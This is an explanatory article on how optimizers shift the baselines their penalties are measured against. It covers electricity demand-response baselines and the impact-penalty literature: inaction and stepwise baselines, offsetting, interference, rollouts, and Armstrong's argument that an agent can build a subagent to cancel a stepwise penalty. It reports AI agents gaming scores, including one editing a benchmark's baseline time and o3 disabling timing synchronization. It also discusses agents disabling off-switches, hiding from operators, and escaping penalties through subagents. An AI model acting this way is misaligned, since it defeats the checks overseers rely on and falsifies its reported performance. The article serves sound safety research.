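# Optimizers that move the baseline their constraints are measured against

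## What it means for a system to move its own baseline

Many rules and penalties judge a result by comparing it with a baseline, which may be a state, a quantity or a model. Electricity companies pay customers for using less power than they normally would. A sales team's bonus may depend on beating last year's figures, and the designers of a household robot may deduct points for every change it makes to the house beyond its task. In each case, the party under the rule may be able to influence the baseline as well as the result. It can then satisfy the rule by shifting the baseline, without achieving the rule's purpose. The same problem arises with any optimizer, meaning any system that picks actions to raise a score, whether a learning program, an AI agent, a firm or a worker.

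In a hypothetical example, a plant normally uses 100 units of electricity a day. The power company sets a baseline by averaging the plant's daily use over five days, then pays the plant $50 for every unit its daily use falls below that baseline. The manager runs idle machines for those five days, raising use to 120 units a day, and then switches them off. Use returns to 100 units a day, and the company pays the plant $1,000 a day even though the plant is using its normal amount of electricity.

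To raise its baseline, the plant bought 20 extra units on each of five days, which cost $5,000 at $50 a unit. It breaks even after five paid days and is $25,000 ahead after thirty. The amount of waste doesn't affect the break-even point, since doubling the extra use doubles both the cost and the daily payment. But it also doubles any profit, so a plant that expects more than five paid days earns the most by wasting as much as its machinery allows.

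How much the plant gains from inflating its baseline depends on how long that baseline stands. If the company recalculated it every day from the latest five days, paid days included, the payments would run $1,000, $800, $600, $400, $200 and then nothing, a total of $3,000 in return for $5,000 of electricity. But an honest plant that permanently cut its use from 100 units to 80 would collect the same shrinking payments. Real programs of this type, called demand response, ask for cuts only on "event days", when the grid is short of power. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) describes programs that leave event days out of the average. This keeps the paid cuts from lowering the baseline, whether it is honest or inflated.

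*Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) derives the general condition for a baseline that averages the last N ordinary days. One extra unit on an ordinary day raises the average by 1/N, so it earns the payment rate divided by N for each event day whose baseline will include that day. For the invented plant, the extra unit costs $50 and earns $10 per event day, so it takes five event days to recover the cost.

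Inflating the baseline can be profitable even when event days are rare. Ellman and Xiao simulated a customer in a program like one run by Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, with a rebate of $3 per kilowatt-hour and about three event days in a season of 150. With a five-day average, their formula gives an expected gain of about six cents per extra kilowatt-hour. That is more than the two cents a customer loses by cycling a battery, but less than the twenty cents it costs to leave appliances running. With better forecasts of the event days, running the appliances became profitable too. The utility's cost per unit of real saving in the simulation was 50% higher with poor forecasts, and 70% higher with good ones, than it was with a customer who could not inflate the baseline.

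### A score minus a distance

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for training programs to make sequences of decisions. At each time step, the environment is in some state, and the program, called the agent, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

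A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away count as 0.86. An agent with a factor of 0 counts only the present step's reward. It would never inflate a baseline the way the plant does, because the extra electricity on each of the five measuring days costs money and brings no return that day. Even if the plant's baseline were permanent, inflating it would be worthwhile only with a daily discount factor above about 0.87.

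In these terms, many baseline rules have the form

score = r − β · d(x, b)

where r is the reward for the task itself, x is the actual outcome and b is the baseline. The deviation measure d is the formula for how far x lies from b, and the number β sets how much that distance counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this form for an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from the baseline. With a well-chosen β, an agent that could save a few steps by walking through a vase loses more from the penalty than it gains, while an agent whose task is an omelette still breaks the eggs. The plant's contract has the opposite sign: the company pays for the gap between b and x, so the plant gains from a high b, whereas a penalized agent gains from a b close to x.

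If the baseline b is fixed, the agent can shrink the distance only by changing the outcome x, as the designer intended. But if b depends on the agent's own choices, the agent can also shrink the distance by moving b. For example, if x is 10 and b is 4, the agent can eliminate the penalty either by lowering x to 4 or by raising b to 10.

When a rule has a movable baseline, the reason is usually that the baseline is a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened if something had gone otherwise. The power company wants to know how much electricity the plant would have used without the payments. The designer of an impact penalty may want to know what the room would look like if the agent had taken only the noop, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Nobody can measure a counterfactual directly, as Wang and Tang point out for electricity, so somebody has to estimate it. The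 most informative data available are often the optimizer's own past behavior or its current situation.

An optimizer can move its baseline without anyone intending it to. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. By that definition, moving the baseline becomes an instrumental goal as soon as the optimizer can affect b and the change in b improves the score. Whether a given system finds the opportunity depends on how well it searches. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) notes that home battery owners who use an automatic controller to minimize their electricity bill may inflate their baseline through it, "perhaps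 without being aware that they are doing so".

### Three routes to the baseline

An optimizer can move a baseline **through the world**. Suppose the power company drops the five-day average and sends an engineer to estimate how much power the plant would use on an ordinary day with its current equipment. The owner can install a wasteful furnace before the visit. The engineer's estimate is then accurate, but it describes a situation that the owner created.

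Impact penalties can have the same weakness. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function of either the starting state or the previous state. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, but the previous state is partly the result of the agent's own actions. The stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses the previous state, comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. If the agent knocked down a wall yesterday, the wall is already missing from today's baseline.

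The invented plant moves its baseline by changing its own record of past behavior, which sets the next baseline. This requires no lasting physical change. The machines are off again and the plant is as it was, but five high readings remain in the company's files. In reinforcement-learning terms, the log is part of the state. In Wang and Tang's model of an electricity customer, the state includes the customer's consumption on recent ordinary days, and every ordinary day's choice enters that list.

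The remaining route is **through measurement**, where the optimizer alters the stored or measured baseline itself, as if the plant's manager broke into the company's database and typed 120. In a test from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an AI agent that was supposed to speed up a program added 50 milliseconds to the baseline time, which made its own version look faster.

Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a subtler version in *Low-impact agency*. An agent under an impact penalty must use its model of the world to predict both the baseline and its distance from it, so it has an incentive to change that model until its impact looks low. They consider this incentive stronger than the general one to tamper with rewards, because an agent that has escaped the penalty this way is free to pursue its goals in the real world. They seem right about the incentive, but the agent would also have to plan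 with the distorted model, which should put some limit on how far the distortion goes.

An auditor who checks the numbers against the facts would catch the database break-in but find nothing wrong with the furnace or the idle machines, because in those cases the baseline is what the rule prescribes.

### What does not count as moving the baseline

An optimizer can also falsify the outcome x and leave b alone. For example, the plant could run a cable around its meter on paid days. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model's code switched off the synchronization that the scoring program needed to measure the real running time, so the code appeared to finish almost instantly. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tampering with the program that computes the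 reward and tampering with its inputs. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Write-protecting the baseline would have stopped the 50-millisecond edit, but it would not have kept o3's code from switching off the synchronization.

An optimizer moves its baseline b if b would have been different had the optimizer acted differently. An update that a designer makes on a schedule doesn't meet this test either. If the power company lowers every customer's baseline by 2% each January, the baseline moves, but no customer can affect its new value.

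A system can move its own baseline even when someone else decides when the baseline is updated. A company that measures the plant afresh every January controls the date, but the value still depends on what the plant does that month, so the plant's behavior can change the baseline once a year. The same issue arises in training language models, where engineers sometimes penalize a model for departing from an earlier copy of itself and occasionally replace that copy with the current model. The engineers decide when to replace the copy, but the new copy depends on how the model has changed in the meantime.

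### What the evidence can establish

Wang and Tang prove that a customer who maximizes expected payoff uses at least as much electricity as usual on ordinary days, and at most as much as usual on event days. The result covers any customer for whom more electricity is never worse and each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. It gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which could be zero. The proof assumes that customers maximize expected payoff and doesn't show whether real customers do.

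Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the baseline to the reward, moving the baseline cannot be a means to reward. A path shows only that it might be, so proofs are stronger when they rule something out. Both results assume that the diagram is right.

A simulation can estimate the size of the effect, though it still relies on assumed behavior. Ellman and Xiao's battery study modeled a Honolulu home with solar panels. Without the program, the home drew an average of about 0.1 kilowatts during the evening hours the program covers. With it, the home drew 1.1 kilowatts in those hours on ordinary days and sent 0.4 kilowatts back to the grid on event days. The apparent reduction was therefore 1.5 kilowatts, of which about 1.0 came from the inflated baseline. Ellman and Xiao put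 that share at 66% over the year, and at 73% when the payment rate was five times higher. These figures describe what a near-optimal controller would do at those prices, whether or not any Honolulu household behaves that way.

Experiments provide the best evidence about cause, because researchers can run an actual optimizer and change the baseline while holding everything else constant. But the results are hard to generalize. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in tiny grid worlds that they call "simplistic", and offer the results as a proof of concept. Rates are especially hard to generalize. METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function in the second. Such counts are also likely to be too low, since each of METR's two detection methods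 missed cases that the other caught.

Field records show what people and firms did when real money was at stake, but researchers usually have to infer why. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, found that demand-response baselines can be systematically higher than customers' estimated use, especially among experienced participants, and judged manipulation the likely reason. They had to estimate what those customers would otherwise have used, because nobody can observe it. Even without manipulation, a factory that had just had a busy week would have a baseline above its current needs.

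Published rules are the easiest evidence to check, but they show only which ways of moving a baseline are open. Wang and Tang report that PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, set weekday baselines by averaging the highest four of the last five days. Under that rule, a customer's own record sets its baseline, and the invented plant would need only four wasteful days, at a cost of $4,000. The rule doesn't show whether any PJM customer ever did this or whether anyone at PJM was looking for it.

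## Theory: three baselines for penalizing side effects

An electricity company can leave the details of a baseline to an engineer's judgment, but the designer of an impact penalty has to write the baseline down as a formula. Anyone can then check whether the agent's own actions enter the formula, and work out what a score-maximizing agent would do about it. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that takes action a in state s, and so arrives in state sₜ at time t, receives

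r(s, a) − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here the state sₜ is the outcome, s′ₜ is the baseline state for time t, and r, β and d have the same meanings as before. Let N(s) be the state that follows s when the agent takes the noop, and Nᵗ(s) the state after t noops in a row. The main choices of baseline are then:

- s′ₜ = s₀, the starting-state baseline: the world as it was when the agent began.
- s′ₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), the inaction baseline: the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start.
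- s′ₜ = N(sₜ₋₁), the stepwise inaction baseline: the world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only.

The agent's past actions help determine sₜ₋₁ but don't affect s₀ or Nᵗ(s₀), so the stepwise baseline is the only one of the three that an agent can move by acting. It was still the accepted favorite in 2020, according to *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name). It was favored because the two baselines an agent can't move also have serious faults.

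*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) interprets each baseline as an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes people have already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes they have set good processes going, and the stepwise baseline assumes they keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

### Measuring the distance

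One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. In a deterministic world, it is a discount factor raised to the power of the fewest steps needed to get from x to y. It equals 1 if the world is already in y and 0 if y can't be reached. The deviation measure 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

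Their relative reachability measure avoids this by taking in every state, not only the baseline. It is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Each term measures how much harder s is to reach now than it would be from the baseline. If s is easier to reach, the term is zero. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

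Attainable utility, proposed by Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions, each representing a goal that someone might later set. If V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s under one of these functions, the measure averages the absolute difference between V(s′ₜ) and V(sₜ) over the set. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because, if doing nothing would lead to the agent being shut down, hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

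An invented example shows how much it matters whether a penalty counts gained options as well as lost ones. A vase can be in one of three states: on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge, safely off the belt, or broken. The agent can reach all three states while the vase is intact, but only the broken state once it breaks. Suppose the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline is the broken state, and reachability counts only whether a state can be reached at all. Relative reachability is then zero, because the rescue has closed off no options. If gains count too, the distance is 2/3, because two of the three states can be reached after the rescue but not from the baseline.

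### A fixed starting state invites interference

The starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, it also penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. Turner and colleagues point out that even the moving hands of a clock would add to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer eats any sushi dish that reaches the end of the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to s₀. An agent that only has to cross the room can lower its penalty through interference, by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

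For some time, researchers had examples of interference but no definition. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) supplies a test that removes the task reward, leaving only the reward or penalty for side effects. If some way of acting then scores higher than doing nothing, there is an incentive to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the restaurant example. Both inaction baselines pass it in any deterministic world, because an agent that does nothing ends up in its baseline state and receives a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

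Randomness complicates this. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walking into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when the vase would have fallen, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when it would have stayed intact. They conclude that the baseline has to follow what would have happened in that particular case, rather than an average over the possibilities. A simulation can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but they see no clear way to do it outside a simulation.

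### An inaction baseline invites offsetting

Krakovna credits the idea of comparing with inaction to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI maximizes u − μR, where u is the score for its task, μ is a weight, and R measures the difference between the world where the signal gets through and the world where the gas blocks it.

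Even this baseline is hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, the designers would probably just try again, so the "world without the AI" might contain the AI a few minutes later. Later researchers mostly use a string of noops as the baseline instead. Lindner and colleagues observe that this is not quite the same, because an idle agent can still affect the world by being there. For instance, people may react to seeing it. Armstrong and Levinstein address this by putting the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody can see whether it is running.

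The agent could still distort this baseline by tampering with the model used to predict it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but admit that this "does not feel fully reassuring".

The bad incentive arises after the task is done. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for saving items thrown out by mistake. It rescues a vase and collects the reward. In the inaction baseline the vase is gone, so the robot keeps incurring a penalty for as long as the vase survives. It can end the penalty by throwing the vase away.

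The three-state example shows that changing the penalty weight β won't fix this. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for taking the vase off the belt just before it falls, 20 time steps remain, the penalty counts gains as well as losses, and β is 0.3. The rescued vase is 2/3 away from the baseline, so the agent loses 0.2 points per step, or 4 points over the 20 steps if it leaves the vase safe. If it puts the vase straight back, the vase stays intact for two steps and then breaks, for a total penalty of 0.4 points. Raising β widens this gap, and at 7.5 the penalty cancels the reward even for a rescue that the agent immediately reverses. Lowering β narrows the gap, but at any β above zero the agent still scores higher by putting the vase back than by leaving it safe.

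In this example, offsetting disappears if the measure ignores gains and reachability has no discount, because the distance is then zero from the start. But such a measure ignores all reversible changes, such as leaving every drawer in the house open. A designer who wants the agent to avoid those too will run into offsetting again.

A baseline without the agent is still used to judge results. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the line between beneficial and harmful performance at the value of the future with no agent deployed. It measures how bad a harmful outcome is by how far its value falls from that line toward the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Because this baseline is used for evaluation and is not part of the agent's reward, it gives the agent no reason to undo its own work.

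### The stepwise baseline and the falling vase

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop offsetting. When the agent rescues the vase, the result is compared with a world where it stood still for that one step and the vase fell, so it receives a 0.2-point penalty. At the next step, the comparison starts with the vase already safe, so the agent receives no penalty if it does nothing. It is penalized only once for the rescue, and putting the vase back would not reduce that penalty.

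The drawback is that earlier damage, like the wall knocked down yesterday, becomes part of the baseline. This would be harmless if the agent always received the full penalty for the damage when it acted, but many effects take longer than one step to appear.

Suppose that an agent on the roof of a tall building lets go of a vase, and that the penalty compares only the condition of the vase from step to step:

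1. At time 1 the vase is in the air. Had the agent done nothing, it would still be holding the vase. Both vases are intact, so there is no penalty.
2. At time 2 the vase is lower down. The baseline now starts from time 1, when the vase was already falling, so it contains the same falling vase.
3. At time 3 the vase hits the ground and breaks. The baseline starts from time 2 and contains a broken vase too.

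The agent has destroyed the vase without receiving a penalty. The standard fix is to use inaction rollouts. At time 1, a model of the world predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks two steps later in the rollout from the actual state, but stays in the agent's hand in the rollout from the baseline. The agent receives a penalty for that difference at time 1, when it lets go.

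The size of the agent's penalty depends on how the formula compares the rollouts. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time step, which is simple to compute but misses whatever happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at every later step, giving the one k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. A lasting effect that begins m steps later therefore counts for γᵐ of its full size. With γ at 0.9, the vase counts for 81%, but a lasting effect that begins 50 steps later counts for only about 0.5%.

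Reachability and attainable utility look ahead in a sense, because they depend on what the agent could do next. If the vase is beyond saving, these measures register the loss as soon as the agent lets go. Rollouts matter most for them when the agent could still step in. Turner and colleagues give the case of an agent that people will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch at the first step gives the agent only one more step of running time than waiting would, because it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is 1. If the baseline were the agent being off, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996.

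*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method. It keeps the comparison with a fixed baseline action but adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This addresses the choice of β but doesn't make the baseline harder to move, because the comparison still starts from whatever state the agent has reached.

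### When undoing is the right thing to do

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm in advance, and the penalty stands whether or not the harm happens. Vika argues that this is a basic trade-off, because the feature of the stepwise baseline that removes offsetting also removes the agent's reason to prevent a delayed effect once it is under way.

Her simplest example is an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. In the version that she and her colleagues analyze in the future-tasks paper, wind will blow through the open door and knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase and the agent receives a penalty. From the next step on, the default includes the open door and the coming breakage. Suppose the penalty for the predicted breakage is 5 points and closing the door takes time worth 1 point. The agent loses 5 points if it walks away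 and at least 6 if it closes the door, so it walks away. If the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, the agent could lose about 5 more points by closing the door, because saving the vase is now a departure from the default.

Under the inaction baseline, the house still has a closed door and an intact vase however many steps have passed. The agent can avoid the penalty for the vase by shutting the door, so it gives up the 1 point to shut it. This is technically offsetting, since the agent reverses its own earlier action, but here the designer wants it to.

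In her other example, a car must drive along a straight road from A to B, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized. By the time the car reaches the light, running it is the default and adds no further penalty, while braking would probably bring one. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop.

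Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that these cases call for a penalty that reflects what matters to people, since a dead pedestrian matters and a pigeon startled into flight doesn't. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should distinguish the two, and that killing a pedestrian removes far more options than startling a pigeon. Her point was that a penalty with a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to reverse a delayed effect, whatever its size. She seems right. A better deviation measure would increase the penalty for accelerating, but the agent would receive the same penalty whether or not it then braked.

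Whether an effect should be undone depends on the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so shutting it afterward undoes nothing the designer wanted. Throwing away the rescued vase defeats the purpose of the rescue, which was to keep it whole. A baseline made only of states and noops contains no information about which effects the designer wanted.

### Two repairs

Krakovna prefers to go back to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and use the task reward to protect the results of the task. The designer rewards the agent at every step while the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. If the agent in the three-state example receives 1 point a step for an intact vase and is penalized 0.2, it will leave the vase where it is. This works for any β below 1.5. She argues that this division of labor is reasonable because nobody can list everything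 an agent should not do, but a designer ought to be able to say what the finished task looks like.

Lindner and colleagues find three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other damage the agent does while keeping the task done. Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards that arrive along the way. And an agent that earns points for as long as the vase stays whole has a new reason to avoid being switched off. Attainable utility partly addresses the shutdown problem because it also penalizes the agent for what it gains by staying on, but the designer then has to balance that penalty against the continuing reward.

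For designers who can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline becomes the world in which the agent has done nothing since the rescue. The vase is intact in that world, so putting it back on the belt would only add to the penalty. On the trip to the store, the agent isn't rewarded until it arrives, so it still has a reason to shut the door on its way out. Krakovna assumes that rewards are rare and never given for partial progress, and she keeps rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects.

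This repair lets the agent move the baseline again, because the restarted baseline depends on the state the agent was in when the reward arrived. An agent that breaks things on the way to a reward is penalized for the damage until it gets there, and after that the damage is part of the baseline. The agent therefore has a reason to reach the next reward quickly after doing damage. How serious this is depends on how often rewards arrive. If one arrived at every step, the restarted baseline would be N(sₜ₋₁), which is the stepwise baseline.

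Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph of the environment to separate the two kinds of offsetting. A designer could mark the states that follow from reaching the goal, stop the agent from tampering with those, and let it undo everything else. The agent couldn't break the rescued vase, because its being intact follows from the rescue, but it could close the door, because reaching the store doesn't cause the door to be open. The proposal needs a correct causal graph, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a single goal.

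### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard. Krakovna and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when the baseline is a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Lindner and colleagues add that the baseline of doing nothing from the start can have the same problem. If an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from that point is also fatal.

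They conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, and that nobody knows a general way to design one for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues take the opposite view in the future-tasks paper. They say a baseline represents what happens by default and is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause, so the agent isn't responsible if the default is bad.

The answer is convincing for a cleaning robot in a house where a pipe is about to burst, but less so for a driver, because an agent in control of a car is responsible for the crash that follows if it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline handles this case better than a string of noops does, since without the AI a human would presumably be driving. But this helps only if the comparison starts before the AI takes over, and the stepwise baseline starts from the previous moment, when the AI was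 already driving.

The obvious alternative is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues warn that writing a safe policy by hand takes time and isn't always possible. Alex Turner suggested in the comments on Krakovna's post that designers could train a simpler policy to represent what normally happens. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that even inaction is not so well defined in the real world, though toy environments usually have a noop built in.

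Rollouts have the same problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it leaves the ground and then does nothing, so it can't prepare to land, and the agent is penalized for a fall that would never have happened. They propose using the agent's own policy for the rollout of its action. This might also help with the open door, since opening it would incur a smaller penalty if the policy includes closing it. But the agent would have to follow the policy afterwards, and a stepwise penalty gives it little incentive to do so.

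### Worlds where everything has large effects

Another objection concerns chaotic systems, in which small causes have large consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice rather than Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The world is now very different from the one without the AI, but nobody would want to count making breakfast as a high-impact action.

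Lindner and colleagues argue that both inaction baselines give misleading penalties in such environments. Almost any action, even moving about, will eventually change the weather, so the penalty for acting is always large and the agent does best by doing nothing. If the designer lowers β until the agent moves, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather.

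Armstrong and Levinstein give two answers. The first is to describe the world by a huge number of coarse facts, possibly billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The second is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. If the AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the election, then Alice's estimated chance of winning is the same with or without the breakfast, and the penalty is zero.

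Lindner and colleagues prefer comparing probabilities to comparing coarse facts, though in 2021 they knew of no working version of the former. Coarse facts can include the weather, and an advanced system may choose its own way of describing the world. Better prediction also makes the problem worse, because an AI that could work out the effect of the apricots would be penalized for serving them.

Comparing probabilities also conflicts with the lesson of the example in which a person knocks over the vase one time in ten. Without the agent, the chance of a broken vase is 10%. An agent that always stopped the person, and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave that chance unchanged. Averaging over possible courses of events therefore avoids penalizing the agent for chaos, but lets it offset damage it causes with damage it prevents. Following a single course of events prevents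 this offsetting but penalizes the agent for chaos, and none of these proposals avoids both problems.

### Looking only forward

Naiff and Goel discuss a variant called the future inaction baseline. It compares Nᵏ(sₜ), the state after k noops from now, with the state after one action and k − 1 noops. This is close to a stepwise baseline with a rollout of fixed length. Its advantage is that the agent only has to predict the effects of its next action, and nobody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had done nothing since it began.

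They find two faults in it. First, a self-driving car that enters a curve and does nothing will crash, as on the winding road. Second, k has to be large enough to cover the delayed effects that matter.

Naiff and Goel also consider letting the agent choose a whole plan for the next k steps and comparing its result with k steps of doing nothing. This is in effect an inaction baseline that restarts with each plan. The agent may offset its own actions within the k steps, and effects that appear later escape the penalty. They regard this as a reasonable compromise. A robot that goes out for groceries should close the door behind it, and undoing something a few minutes old seldom does much harm. Reversing a change from years ago is much riskier, because other people will have made decisions that depend on it. That is a good reason to limit offsetting, but it doesn't settle how long the limit should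 be, and harms that take longer than k steps to appear still go unpenalized.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Can the agent move it? | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | No | Interference: stopping changes that the agent didn't cause |
| Inaction | Nᵗ(s₀) | Not by acting in the world, though it might distort its own prediction | Offsetting: undoing the task after collecting the reward |
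| Inaction, restarted at each reward | Noops from the last rewarded state | Yes, at each reward | Reaching the next reward quickly after doing damage |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | N(sₜ₋₁) | Yes, at every step | Letting a delayed harm happen once the agent has paid for it |
| Future inaction | Nᵏ(sₜ) | Yes, at every step | The same, and causing harm that appears after more than k steps |

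## Theory: how a second agent can cancel a stepwise penalty

A penalty with a stepwise baseline is zero whenever the agent does nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* counts this as an advantage, but in a series of forum posts in early 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that it lets a capable agent escape the penalty. The agent builds a subagent, a second agent with the same goal, and then does nothing while the subagent pursues that goal.

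### Why the penalty disappears

Armstrong's argument has four steps:

1. The agent builds the subagent and accepts whatever penalty the construction brings.
2. From then on, the agent takes only the noop. Each state therefore follows from the previous one by a noop, so sₜ = N(sₜ₋₁).
3. The stepwise baseline is N(sₜ₋₁) by definition. In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the actual state and the baseline are identical.
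4. The distance between a state and itself is zero under any of the deviation measures. The agent incurs no further penalty, and the subagent can pursue the task however it likes, provided the agent can go on doing nothing.

The subagent's work appears in both states because by then the subagent is part of the environment, as is the damage from a wall knocked down yesterday. Turner and colleagues wanted the baseline to allow for people's responses to the agent, but the formula treats a person who reacts to the agent the same way as a machine the agent built.

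The assumption of a deterministic world matters less than it seems. In a random world, the actual state and the baseline state may differ even when the agent does nothing, and Armstrong notes that the penalty then partly measures randomness. But attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues compute it, compares what the agent can expect to achieve after its action with what it can expect to achieve after a noop. When the action is itself a noop, the two are equal, so the penalty is zero even in a random world.

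Cancelling the penalty depends more on other assumptions. The agent must be able to build a subagent and plan far enough ahead to see the benefit. It must also receive the reward when the subagent does the work. If the task requires the agent itself to be in a particular place, Armstrong suggests the subagent could carry it there.

The agent must also gain more from the subagent than it loses in time, reward and penalties by building it. Armstrong expects that it usually will, because the penalty hinders the agent, and removing a hindrance should be worth a few steps. That is plausible for a long task, but an agent that can finish in three steps has little reason to build a subagent.

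### A robot that must not learn to teleport

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives an example set in a grid world. A robot earns its reward by standing on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The ability to teleport represents great power, which the designer wants to keep the robot from gaining.

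The designer therefore adds an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The penalty depends on how much each move changes the robot's ability to collect that reward. The robot begins two moves from a teleporter, and so far the penalty works. If it is large enough, the robot stays two moves from a teleporter all the way down the corridor, zigzagging because the alcoves vary in depth.

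Now suppose the parts for a subagent are lying nearby. The robot can assemble them without moving any closer to a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter. Its attainable utility doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing. The subagent walks to the teleporter in two turns and reaches the blue button on the third, so the robot saves time if walking down the corridor would take over three turns longer than building the subagent.

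A powerful subagent would normally increase what the robot could achieve, so switching it on would bring a penalty. Armstrong avoids this by building a condition into the subagent's program. If the robot starts to pursue the auxiliary reward, the subagent dismantles itself, or helps or hinders the robot just enough to keep its prospects as they were. Otherwise, the subagent pursues the task. The robot never pursues the auxiliary reward, so the condition never takes effect. But attainable utility depends on how much of that reward the robot could collect if it tried, and the condition keeps that amount constant.

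The robot has to commit to the subagent's program before it finishes building the subagent, because an unfinished subagent that could still be given any program would count as a gain in power. The subagent also has to be able to see which policy the robot is following. Armstrong had no proof that an agent could always meet these conditions. He argued that nobody had proved it impossible, so a superintelligent agent would probably find a way, and he acknowledged that this was the part of his case most open to criticism.

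### Penalties about the agent and penalties about the world

Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if it depends on what this particular agent could do. The term comes from linguistics, where an indexical is a word like "I", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both indexical, since the first measures which states this agent could reach and the second measures how much reward it could collect. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track billions of coarse facts about the world, which Armstrong calls twenty billion questions, is non-indexical because the value of a fact such as the air pressure in Dhaka doesn't depend on who changed it.

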